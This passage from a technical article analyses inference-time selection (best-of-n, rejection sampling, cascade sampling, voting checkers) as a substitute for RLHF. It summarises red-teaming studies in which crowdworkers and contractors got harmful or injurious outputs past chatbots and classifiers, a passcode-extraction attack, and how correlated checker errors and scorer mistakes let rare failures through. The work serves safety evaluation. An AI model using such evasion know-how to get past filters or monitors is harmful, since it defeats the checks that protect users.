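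The corrected number can still be large. According to Sun and colleagues, practical values of $n$ run from 4 to 128, but best-of-n may need 1,000 to 60,000 drafts per message to compete with the best post-training methods. By the usual formula, those draft counts correspond to divergences of about 6 to 10 nats, far below 30.

This gap makes it plausible that, as Erik Jenner suggested, filtering looks safe because nobody filters as hard as replacing RLHF would require. Buck's post gives the example of generating 100 outputs and picking the best, which moves the policy by at most 3.6 nats. Jenner later conceded that an operator might not have to select so hard, because a useful answer doesn't need to be the most convincing one. The amount of selection needed depends on the task and on how often the untrained model already does it well.

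### Sixteen drafts against RLHF at Anthropic

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared rejection sampling with RLHF on early Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Both methods started from the same language model, prompted with 14 example conversations to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both used the same kind of reward model, trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harm.

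For rejection sampling, the software drew 16 drafts at each turn and kept the 2 that the reward model rated least harmful. For RLHF, the team trained the chatbot to get higher scores from the same reward model. Crowdworkers then tried to make the chatbots say harmful things. They made between 1,263 and 1,445 attempts on each rejection-sampling model and between 2,292 and 3,081 on each RLHF model. With every type of model, they saw two replies per turn and chose the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The team also scored each conversation's harmlessness by the lowest score the reward model gave any of the chatbot's replies.

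Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at every size, according to the workers' ratings. Its harmlessness scores were about the same for all three sizes, whereas RLHF's improved as the models grew. The smaller models therefore gained more from rejection sampling with 16 drafts than from RLHF, but at the largest size, 52 billion parameters, RLHF matched the harmlessness score without the extra drafts.

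This is the closest thing to a fair test of replacement from that period, but it has several weaknesses. The reward model that measured harmlessness had also selected the drafts and trained the RLHF models, so both methods had an advantage on that measure. People who re-rated a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. The team never varied the number of drafts, so nobody knows whether 4 would have done as well as 16, or 100 much better. The selection was also milder than the number 16 suggests. If the workers' judgements matched the reward model's, they chose the second-best of 16 replies, which is about as good as the best of 6 if the scores are normally distributed.

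The researchers also thought that the rejection-sampling models were hard to attack because they were evasive. This fits the fact that rejection sampling can only choose a good reply if one is already among the drafts. Among 16 drafts replying to a hostile message, a vague or evasive answer is probably easy to find, but one that is both safe and useful may be much rarer. Rejection sampling hasn't fully replaced RLHF if the chatbot it produces is harmless because it avoids the question.

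### A chatbot that started with best-of-4

Chai's app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used best-of-n without first applying RL to the policy. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Fine-tuning on standard dialogue data had made it bland.

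The reward model learned from user behavior. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether they would accept the reply without requesting a new one, and a third whether they would do both. These labels cost almost nothing to collect, and the reward model had only 124 million parameters, about 2% of the chatbot's size, so nearly all the expense came from generating the drafts.

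The main test used best-of-4. The team followed at least 10,000 new users in each group for 30 days. The changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
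| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

A 30% increase in retention means, for example, that 13 users in 100 remain instead of 10. This is strong evidence that a small amount of selection can change what real users do. But a companion app can keep people talking in ways that are bad for them, so higher retention does not show that the chatbot behaves well. The experiment did not test honesty or safety, so it shows only that selection can replace RL for one commercial goal.

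More drafts lengthened conversations further, by 6.9% for best-of-8 and 13.6% for best-of-16 compared with best-of-4. However, when the team artificially delayed replies, one extra second shortened conversations by 3% and two seconds by 6.1%. If doubling the drafts made users wait two seconds longer, almost all of the gain would disappear. Doubling the drafts also doubled the computation required, so Irvine and colleagues kept four. According to a Chai blog post, best-of-32 was too slow to test.

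Improving the reward model or the chatbot was more efficient than generating more drafts. Without any extra drafts, training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, and making it ten times larger added about 5. Pygmalion, another team's fine-tuned version of GPT-J, lengthened conversations by 16.4% without selection, while the reward model lengthened them by 36.9% with the original chatbot. Combining Pygmalion with the reward model lengthened them by 54.3%, about one point more than the sum of the separate gains.

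Chai's star ratings also suggest that the best replies are hard to rank. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the messages they rated. Reward models that predicted whether a message would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9 to 10%, while one that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad messages matters more than favouring the best ones. Another reason may be that when 84% of rated messages get four stars, the rating does little to identify the excellent ones. In either case, much of the benefit from these ratings came from avoiding bad replies, which a lenient filter also does.

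After best-of-4, Chai turned to RL. In the blog post, it said it planned to use RL to match the performance of best-of-n with a single pass through the model. Chai's timeline lists the best-of-4 launch in March 2023 and a model trained with PPO two months later. But the company kept rejection sampling, which it had first used in place of RLHF, and applied it on top of the trained model. In December 2023, when it had more GPUs, it moved to best-of-8. In March 2024, it added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. It reports that DPO increased engagement by 20% and that the gain "stacked well" with the existing reward model. Chai's *Applied Research* page lists rejection sampling alongside RLHF among its techniques.

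### Stopping weak drafts early

Plain best-of-n finishes every draft, including those that start badly. Speculative rejection, a method from Sun and colleagues, abandons weak drafts partway through. A graphics processor (GPU) keeps some data in memory for every token of every draft, so it can hold far more short drafts than long ones. The software therefore starts with a very large batch of perhaps 5,000 drafts. When memory is nearly full, it scores the unfinished drafts, discards a fixed fraction with the lowest scores and continues the rest. It repeats this until the remaining drafts are complete, then shows the highest-scoring one.

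This works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example, a user asks how to hack into a bank account. A draft that begins by refusing scores 2.92 early and 8.19 when complete, while one that begins by explaining how hackers work scores −1.88 and then −0.50. Sun and colleagues also generated 1,000 drafts for a prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. A cut-off set at the early score of the draft that finished highest would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. In practice, nobody knows that cut-off in advance, and the software will sometimes discard a draft that scores low early but would have finished with a high score.

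In their experiments, one GPU running speculative rejection matched the reward of best-of-n on 16 to 32 GPUs, with a similar delay. If that saving holds generally, an operator with enough compute for 16 ordinary drafts could select as strictly as best-of-256 or best-of-512, raising the divergence from 1.8 nats to about 4.5 to 5.2. A well-funded service could then reach the lower end of the range that rivals post-training. But 60,000 drafts would still take as much compute as 1,900 to 3,750 ordinary ones, and Chan's $10^{13}$ would remain impossible.

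The saving may also be smaller in a busy chat service. Speculative rejection uses memory that would otherwise be unused early in a reply, but requests from many simultaneous users can fill that memory. The 1,000-draft example used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had post-training, so it is evidence about how much compute selection takes, not about whether selection can replace that training.

### Selecting one segment at a time

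Cascade reward sampling, by Li and colleagues, saves more computation by keeping the good part of a draft and rewriting only what follows. Suppose a reply has eight segments, each with an independent 50% chance of being acceptable. On average, one full draft in $2^8 = 256$ has eight acceptable segments. If the software can instead redraw each segment until it is acceptable before moving on, it needs an average of two attempts per segment, or 16 segments in total, which is as much text as two full replies.

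The method ends a segment where the model becomes unsure what comes next. It measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

$$\mathcal{H}(t) = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and starts a new segment when the entropy reaches a set level. Models tend to be confident within a phrase and uncertain at the start of a new one, so the segments usually contain complete thoughts. The reward model, which learned from complete replies, judges these more accurately than pieces of fixed length.

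The software then scores the reply so far and accepts the new segment with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(r - \tau)/\beta}\right),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\tau$ is a threshold that rises as the reply gets longer. With their setting of $\beta = 0.7$, a segment that leaves the reply one point below the threshold still passes 24% of the time. A strict cut-off raised the average reward for Llama from 8.71 to 9.01 but needed 46% more calls to the language model.

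The next table compares methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Each language-model call produces one token, and replies had at most 128 tokens. The GPT-4 ratings, from 1 to 10, cover both helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Language-model calls | Reward-model calls | Reward score | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 128 | 0 | 5.80 | 5.26 |
| PPO | 128 | 0 | 6.10 | 5.76 |
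| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 7.65 | 5.80 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 833 | 39 | 8.30 | 6.28 |

Best-of-20 scored about as well as PPO in the GPT-4 rating but used 20 times as many language-model calls. Cascade reward sampling did better than both, using about 6.5 times as many calls as one plain reply. On Mistral, it needed 548 calls, about 4.3 times as many as a plain reply.

Cascade reward sampling lost most of its apparent lead over PPO when the replies were scored with a different reward model from the one that had selected the segments. Li and colleagues had downloaded PPO models trained by others, which had probably not been optimised against the reward model in the table. When they scored the Llama replies with the reward model from their Mistral experiments, cascade reward sampling averaged 3.89 and PPO 3.67. When they scored the Mistral replies with the reward model from their Llama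 experiments, cascade reward sampling averaged 6.14, PPO 6.00 and the unaligned model 6.05.

Safety hardly improved. On 520 harmful requests, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the unaligned Llama model, 95% against both PPO and best-of-20, and 93% against cascade reward sampling. Selection with a practical amount of compute didn't make the model refuse reliably, perhaps because refusals were too rare among the drafts or because the reward model didn't score them highly enough.

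Batching requests also causes problems because their segments end at different points. When the software processed four prompts at once and ended their segments at the same points, the average reward on Mistral fell from 12.17 to 9.74 and the number of calls rose from 568 to 927. However, an accepted segment is final, so an operator could show it to the user while the model writes the next one.

### How accurate the partial scores must be

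Both methods rely on scores for unfinished replies. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) calculated how accurate these scores must be for step-by-step selection to be worthwhile. Their goal is to sample a reply of $T$ steps from the ideal RLHF distribution, which is the original policy reweighted by reward. Each step may be a token or a whole sentence.

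A perfect score for a partial reply equals the average of the scores it could have after one more step. An imperfect scorer deviates from this average by a factor of up to $1 + \varepsilon$, and Zhu and Lu call the deviation the Bellman error. They prove that in the worst case, any method that samples from the model and consults such a scorer needs computation that grows at least as fast as

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}.$$

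The table shows the size of this factor, leaving out constants.

| Largest error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 570 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 39 million |

An error that is harmless in a ten-sentence reply can therefore ruin a long chain of reasoning. The error per step has to shrink in proportion to $1/T$ to avoid exponential growth. If it does, a standard method called sequential Monte Carlo needs computation that grows only polynomially with length. It keeps many partial replies, extends each by one step, then copies the promising ones and drops the weak ones.

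Polynomial growth can still be expensive. Their proof guarantees that the output is within a distance $\delta$ of the ideal distribution if the number of partial replies is at least

$$\frac{L^6\, T\, (1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta},$$

where $L$ is the largest factor by which the score can change in one step. For ten sentences, $L = 2$, an error of 1% and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 5,500 partial replies. With an error of 10%, it is 550,000. These numbers are sufficient and may be much higher than necessary, but they don't promise a cheap replacement for RLHF. Longer segments reduce $T$, but they also give the score more room to change in each step, which raises $L$.

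Cascade reward sampling follows a single partial reply, which takes much less computation. For an idealised version of this approach, Zhu and Lu prove that the distance from the ideal distribution is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Ten steps with an error of 1% give a distance of at most 0.2. With an error of 10%, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because the distance cannot exceed 1. An operator can therefore use step-by-step selection for short replies if the scorer judges unfinished text very well, but without such a scorer the search again becomes exponential in the worst case.

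### Why developers move the selection into training

When a chatbot has many users, rejection sampling soon uses more computation than RLHF training would have. For example, an RLHF run might write 10 million drafts and use ten times as much computation to update the weights, for a total equivalent to 110 million drafts. At a million requests a day, best-of-16 writes 15 million extra drafts a day, so it would use as much computation as the training run in about a week. More efficient selection methods delay this point, but each request always takes more computation than writing one draft.

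Fine-tuning on selected replies also lets the gains from selection compound over several rounds. Suppose each round keeps the best of 16 drafts per prompt. If the new model reproduced the best-of-16 distribution perfectly, the best of 16 new drafts would be as good as the best of 256 old ones. After eleven rounds, a single draft would be as good as the best of about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ original drafts, more than in Chan's example, although the developer had drawn only 176 drafts per prompt. Real training falls well short, partly because the drafts become more alike and later rounds have less to select from. But even a fraction of this compounding goes far beyond what a filter can do during use, because each request starts again from the original model.

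Fine-tuning can also help on prompts for which the original model almost never writes a good reply. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so if it learns to answer easy questions directly, it may also start answering hard ones directly. Rejection sampling searches for a good reply to each prompt separately, so finding one for an easy prompt doesn't make it easier to find one for a hard prompt.

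Training doesn't make the scorer's job easier, because in each round it has to rank drafts that were rarer in the original model. But developers can do the strict selection before launch instead of on every request, and Sun and colleagues note that best-of-n played a key role in aligning Llama 2 and Llama 3 in this way.

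## Strict thresholds for rare and severe failures

Some failures are so harmful that an operator wants almost none of them, even if the filter has to discard many good drafts. A filter for one such failure can have a very strict threshold and still need few drafts, because it ignores general quality and most drafts contain nothing harmful. Suppose a share $b$ of drafts is harmful, the scorer catches nearly all of them, and it wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If these shares are the same for every prompt, the expected number of drafts per reply is about

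$$\frac{1}{(1-b)(1-f)}.$$

With $b$ at 2.4% and $f$ at 25%, the filter needs 1.4 drafts on average. Even if the scorer rejected 90% of the harmless drafts, the average would be only about ten. A filter that replaces RLHF may need thousands, because it has to find drafts that are good in every respect.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calculates the smallest share of drafts that any filter must reject. If a share $\mu$ of drafts is bad and the operator tolerates a share $\alpha$ among the accepted ones, this minimum is $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$. Going from 2.4% bad drafts to 1 in 100,000 requires rejecting only 2.4% of drafts, and any further drafts the filter rejects are harmless ones. On one set of factual questions in Kotte's tests, the models' answers were wrong 80% of the time, so reaching a 10% error rate would mean rejecting at least 78% of them.

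### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested how reliable such a filter could become. The team built a system to continue stories without injuring any characters. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, on fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, the model wrote a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury or made an existing one worse. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. When labellers were unsure about a training example, the team treated it as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

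To choose the threshold, the team asked contractors to compare pairs of unfiltered continuations, then calculated how often the contractors had preferred the ones that would pass each threshold. A rate of 50% would mean that filtering did not make the continuations worse. The team picked the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%, which meant discarding any continuation with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%.

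Without the filter, 2,447 of 100,033 test continuations contained an injury, about 1 in 41. With the first classifier, the estimated rate was 1 in 33,000, roughly 800 times lower. Each row of the table adds a kind of training data to the row above.

| Training data | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Failures per 100,000 after filtering (95% interval) | Harmless continuations rejected | Raters preferring filtered text |
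|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus paraphrased attacks | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The team could not get these failure rates by counting misses among the accepted test continuations, because that would underweight prompts whose drafts are usually rejected. Among single drafts that pass, a prompt with a 10% acceptance rate appears one-ninth as often as a prompt with a 90% rate, but software that redraws until a draft passes answers both equally often. The team therefore estimated each prompt's acceptance rate from 100 further drafts and weighted the prompt by the inverse of that rate. They warned that, with so few misses, the true failure rate could be substantially higher than the estimate.

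Difficult prompts also increased the number of drafts needed. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random continuations, which suggests 1.3 drafts per accepted one, but they rejected 50–60% during actual rejection sampling, which raised the number to between 2 and 2.5.

Raters hardly noticed the filter, even though Ziegler and colleagues counted a prompt as a loss if nothing passed within 100 attempts. They left open whether this holds for chatbots, and it may not. A story can continue in many harmless ways, but if a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, every useful answer has to discuss poisoning, so a very strict filter could reject the drafts that help.

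A threshold of 0.2% also requires a scorer that can tell small probabilities apart. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a safety model that reasons before giving a verdict and scores 99.8% of cases at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

### What attacks on the classifier changed

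Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to write injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe, because random stories don't test a filter against someone looking for its weaknesses. They used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful attacks and produce more, then trained new classifiers on the results. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. Every classifier had the same number of training examples, so any improvement came from the kind of example.

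The training made attacks slower. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to get an injury past the first classifier and 26 minutes to get one past the last. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. One researcher, who rated the successful attacks without knowing which classifier each had got past, judged that they also became somewhat less blatant. The failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change, but the comparison was between two misses and three, too few to detect a moderate improvement.

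Blatant failures were still possible. After using the tool for about an hour, a researcher found an accepted continuation that began, "His heart exploded, and he died instantly."

The team later wrote that its first announcement had been too positive and that it had fallen well short of its goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. In a follow-up test with an ordinary cut-off of 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted snippets as harmless, although most contained injuries. It had barely learned from examples of this kind. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier picking up on the contractors' style. They did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, since they had used small models and retrained them too rarely.

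### Repeated checks with regeneration

Redwood's filter scored each draft once. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) instead have $n$ copies of a language model judge each draft separately, and the software accepts the draft if at least $k$ approve. Otherwise the generator writes a new draft and the copies vote again. The copies can disagree because the software samples their verdicts at random, just as it samples drafts.

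If each checker approves a given draft with probability $q$, the draft passes with probability

$$p(q) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}.$$

Let $q_g$ be the approval probability for good drafts, $q_b$ the one for bad drafts, and $c$ the cost of one check relative to writing one draft. The share of bad replies among those shown, and the cost per reply in units of one draft, are then

$$\frac{b\,p(q_b)}{b\,p(q_b) + (1-b)\,p(q_g)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1 + nc}{b\,p(q_b) + (1-b)\,p(q_g)}.$$

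A program tries many combinations of $n$ and $k$ and drops each one that another combination beats on both compute and failure rate. From the rest, the operator picks the one that uses the least compute and still meets the target failure rate.

In their first task, GPT-4o-mini solved a short algebra problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 runs. Checkers approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones, and a check cost 29% as much as a draft. With six checkers, the formulas give the following results.

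| Approvals required | Wrong answers among those shown | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 15.5% | 6.5 drafts |
| 4 of 6 | 3.7% | 8.8 drafts |

When Watts and Sokol ran the system until it had accepted 1,000 answers, 15.6% were wrong. Requiring one more approval would cut the failure rate by about three quarters and raise the cost of running the system by about a third. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predictions and results both fit a threshold of three.

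In the second task, a customer-service bot had to keep a passcode secret from a user whose prompt was designed to extract it. The bot leaked the code in 22% of drafts and in 3.2% of the replies that passed the vote. The formula predicted 2.2%, which was too low because it uses the same approval rate for all bad drafts. Some bad drafts are more likely to be approved than others, so they are more common among the drafts that pass. A second estimate, which uses a separate approval rate for each sampled draft, was 4.2%.

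Watts and Sokol also calculate how much compute a failure rate of one in a trillion would take. The simple formula gives 50 times the compute of an unchecked reply on the algebra task and 41 times on the passcode task. With separate approval rates, the figures rise to 109 and 160. They prove that failures fall exponentially as compute grows, provided that the possible reply with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible replies is astronomical. The proof also implies that as the vote becomes stricter, the system increasingly returns only the single most-approved reply, which for many risky prompts could be a refusal.

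### When every checker misses the same drafts

Repeated checks greatly reduce the miss rate if their mistakes are independent. If three such checks each miss 5% of bad drafts, and a draft must pass all three, only $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%, of bad drafts get through. But suppose that 1% of bad drafts pass every check. Each check can still have a 5% miss rate overall if it misses about 4% of the rest, but the combined miss rate can't fall below 1%.

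| Checks that must all approve | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 1% of bad drafts fool every checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

The correlation between any two checks in the right-hand column is only 0.19, but it makes the miss rate of three checks 80 times higher than if the checks were independent.

In Redwood's test data, only four of the 2,447 injuries got past any of the four classifiers, but one of those injuries got past all four. If the misses had been independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 600 million. Requiring all four classifiers to approve would still have left one miss, compared with two or three for each classifier alone. The overlap is not surprising, since the classifiers shared most of their training data, but copies of a single model have even more in common.

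Checkers from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. With an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of $k$ judges, the panel is worth

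$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Here $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

This measure can still underestimate how often rare failures get through. The three checks in the table, with a correlation of 0.19, also come to about 2.2 effective votes. That many independent checks would miss about 0.15% of bad drafts, but the three miss 1%. The number of effective votes depends on how much the checks agree on average, while a strict filter's miss rate depends on the few bad drafts that pass every check.

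Choosing more accurate judges may not reduce the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are accurate or that share a developer or base architecture. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. None of these studies tested safety filters, where the overlap may differ.

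### How many clean trials a strict claim needs

An operator who wants to claim a very low failure rate has to test the whole system, since multiplying the miss rates of separate checks can be so misleading. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

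The operator therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the operator needs about 474,000 trials to support the same claim.

Redwood's test was too small to support a claim of 1 failure in 100,000. The first classifier accepted about 73,000 of the test continuations, so even without any misses the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 1 in 24,000. Labels are another obstacle. Redwood's labellers disagreed with each other on 391 of the 100,033 snippets, hundreds of times the failure rate that such a claim allows. Even after a more trusted person settled the disagreements, some of the recorded misses were debatable, such as one in which a character tells another that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met.

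The bound also limits what Watts and Sokol can conclude from their samples. Their 100 runs on the algebra problem produced 62 wrong answers. Even if none of those would fool every checker, up to 4.7% of wrong answers in general still might. If 4.7% did, no number of checks could bring the failure rate below about 7%, let alone to one in a trillion.

The trials have to be independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Testing 300 drafts for each of 1,000 prompts is not equivalent to testing 300,000 prompts, because failures may occur on prompts that the test left out. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero failure rates published by AI developers. Some came from repeated runs of one task, and others counted tasks on which the system had up to 30 attempts. Neither kind of count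 fits the formula directly, and a bare "0%" may be rounded.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests, crediting Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised the bound in 1983. If 299 prompts produce no failures, that is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. But a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench collection of harmful requests, barely helps to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, because it is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one.

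Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per trial. In Kaur's example, a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In the comparison of failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. If the team breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure provides no evidence, however high its usual success rate. In practice, the two rates are hard to know.

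### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Recent methods use the same statistics to choose the threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) start with a list of candidate thresholds and a set of answers that people or software have marked right or wrong. For each threshold, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answers it would accept. They then use the most lenient threshold whose bound is below the target error rate. If none qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

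Since the method examines $K$ thresholds, each bound needs a higher confidence level than the final claim. If $n$ accepted answers contain no errors, the bound is about

$$\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. One threshold and a $\delta$ of 5% give $3/n$ again. With 20 thresholds the bound is $6/n$, so a target of 1 in 100,000 requires about 600,000 accepted answers without an error.

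The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, that the model and its sampling settings stay fixed, and that the operator lists the thresholds before seeing the results. The algorithm printed in the paper takes its thresholds from the test data, which breaks the last condition, and omits the correction for $K$, so the proof doesn't cover it. The method abstains after a rejection. An operator who redraws instead has to test the whole redrawing loop, because redrawing gives more weight to difficult prompts, as Redwood found.

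In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for replies sampled on the condition that their score is high enough, as they are with a threshold filter. They tested the method on false claims in biographies and on mathematics problems. Their guarantee limits the average loss over repeated calibrations, so the loss at the threshold from any one calibration can still exceed the target. The guarantee assumes that the test prompts and future prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also requires the system to abstain with a small fixed probability $\beta$ before any filtering, and counts an abstention as correct.

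Their basic rule adds $1/(\beta(n+1))$ to the measured loss to allow for the unseen prompt. With $\beta$ at 1% and a target of 1 in 100,000, this correction alone requires ten million calibration prompts. The rule also assumes that the operator knows each prompt's exact acceptance rate. In practice the team estimates that rate from sampled drafts, so the guarantee applies to a sampler that chooses among those drafts. This sampler approaches the real one as the data grows.

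Some guarantees limit false alarms or costs but not the miss rate. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds for several filters that run in a fixed order, such as a safety filter followed by an uncertainty filter, and guarantees that the average cost of each filter's interventions stays within a budget. If every refusal has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.02 means that the safety filter refuses at most 2% of requests on average, but the guarantee does not limit how many harmful replies pass. The guarantee assumes exchangeable data, finite scores, costs with known limits, and budgets that some threshold can meet.

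An operator who has only harmless examples faces the same limitation. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that a threshold set on $m$ independent safe examples keeps false alarms below the chosen rate plus a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and a $\delta$ of 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. Safe examples can't reveal how many unsafe ones would pass.

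All of these methods need future data to resemble the data used to set the threshold. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the models' error rate was above the target, the error rate among accepted answers was also above the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help. A monitor that was told whether each answer was correct made no false certifications, but only because it certified none of the 16 cases. For rare and severe failures, the change in data may also be deliberate, since an attacker can keep trying new prompts until one gets past the threshold.

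## How errors in the scorer grow with the strictness of selection

A scorer sometimes rates a bad reply far too highly, and the filter then accepts it. The harm grows as the filter rejects more of the other drafts, because rejecting them makes each draft that passes more likely to be sent.

### How much more likely a bad reply can become

Behind a threshold filter with acceptance rate $a$, as the formula for the filtered distribution implies, no reply can become more than $1/a$ times as likely:

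$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{a(x)}.$$

The backstop in the earlier worked example accepts 97.7% of drafts, so it can make a reply at most 1.02 times as likely. The strictest filter accepts about one draft in 12,000, so it can make a reply up to about 12,000 times as likely. If the policy produces a dangerous reply once in a million drafts and the scorer gives it the highest possible score, users would see it about 1.02 times per million replies with the backstop and about 12,000 times per million, or 1.2% of all replies, with the strictest filter.

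The same limit applies to average harm. If $h(y) \ge 0$ is the harm a reply does, multiplying both sides by $h(y)$ and adding up over all replies gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[h] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]}{a}.$$

This holds however wrong the scorer is, even if an enemy designed it.

Best-of-$n$ can raise a reply's probability by a factor of at most $n$, because the reply can win only if it is among the $n$ drafts, which happens with probability at most $n\,\pi(y \mid x)$. A threshold filter with a cap on attempts has the same limit. With a cap of four drafts, the factor is at most 4, even on a prompt where only one draft in a thousand passes.

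RLHF has no such fixed limit. In the worked example, a filter with a threshold of 1.57, best-of-27 and the ideal RLHF policy all reach a mean score of 2. If the scorer mistakenly rates an extremely rare bad reply at 10, the filter makes that reply 17 times as likely, the same increase it gives a reply rated 1.6. Best-of-27 makes it at most 27 times as likely. The RLHF policy multiplies its probability by $e^{2 \times 10 - 2}$, or about 66 million. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* notes that this ratio can be exponential in the score.

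The bound applies to a single selection, and the bounds for repeated selections multiply. Over a conversation of 20 turns, a filter that accepts 97.7% of drafts can make a particular sequence of replies up to 1.6 times as likely, while one that accepts 5.8% can make a sequence up to about 5,000 times as likely after three turns. Selecting segment by segment has the same effect within one reply. In the earlier example, selecting over eight segments cut the work from generating 256 full replies to the equivalent of two, but the factor is still 256. Methods that reduce the computation needed for strict selection therefore also make it easier to amplify the scorer's mistakes.

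### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a general version of this idea before RLHF chatbots existed. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market. If the program maximises its winnings, it may cause a crash, because nobody told it that crashes are bad. Taylor's alternative, the $q$-quantilizer, ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share $q$ (*When to use quantilization*).

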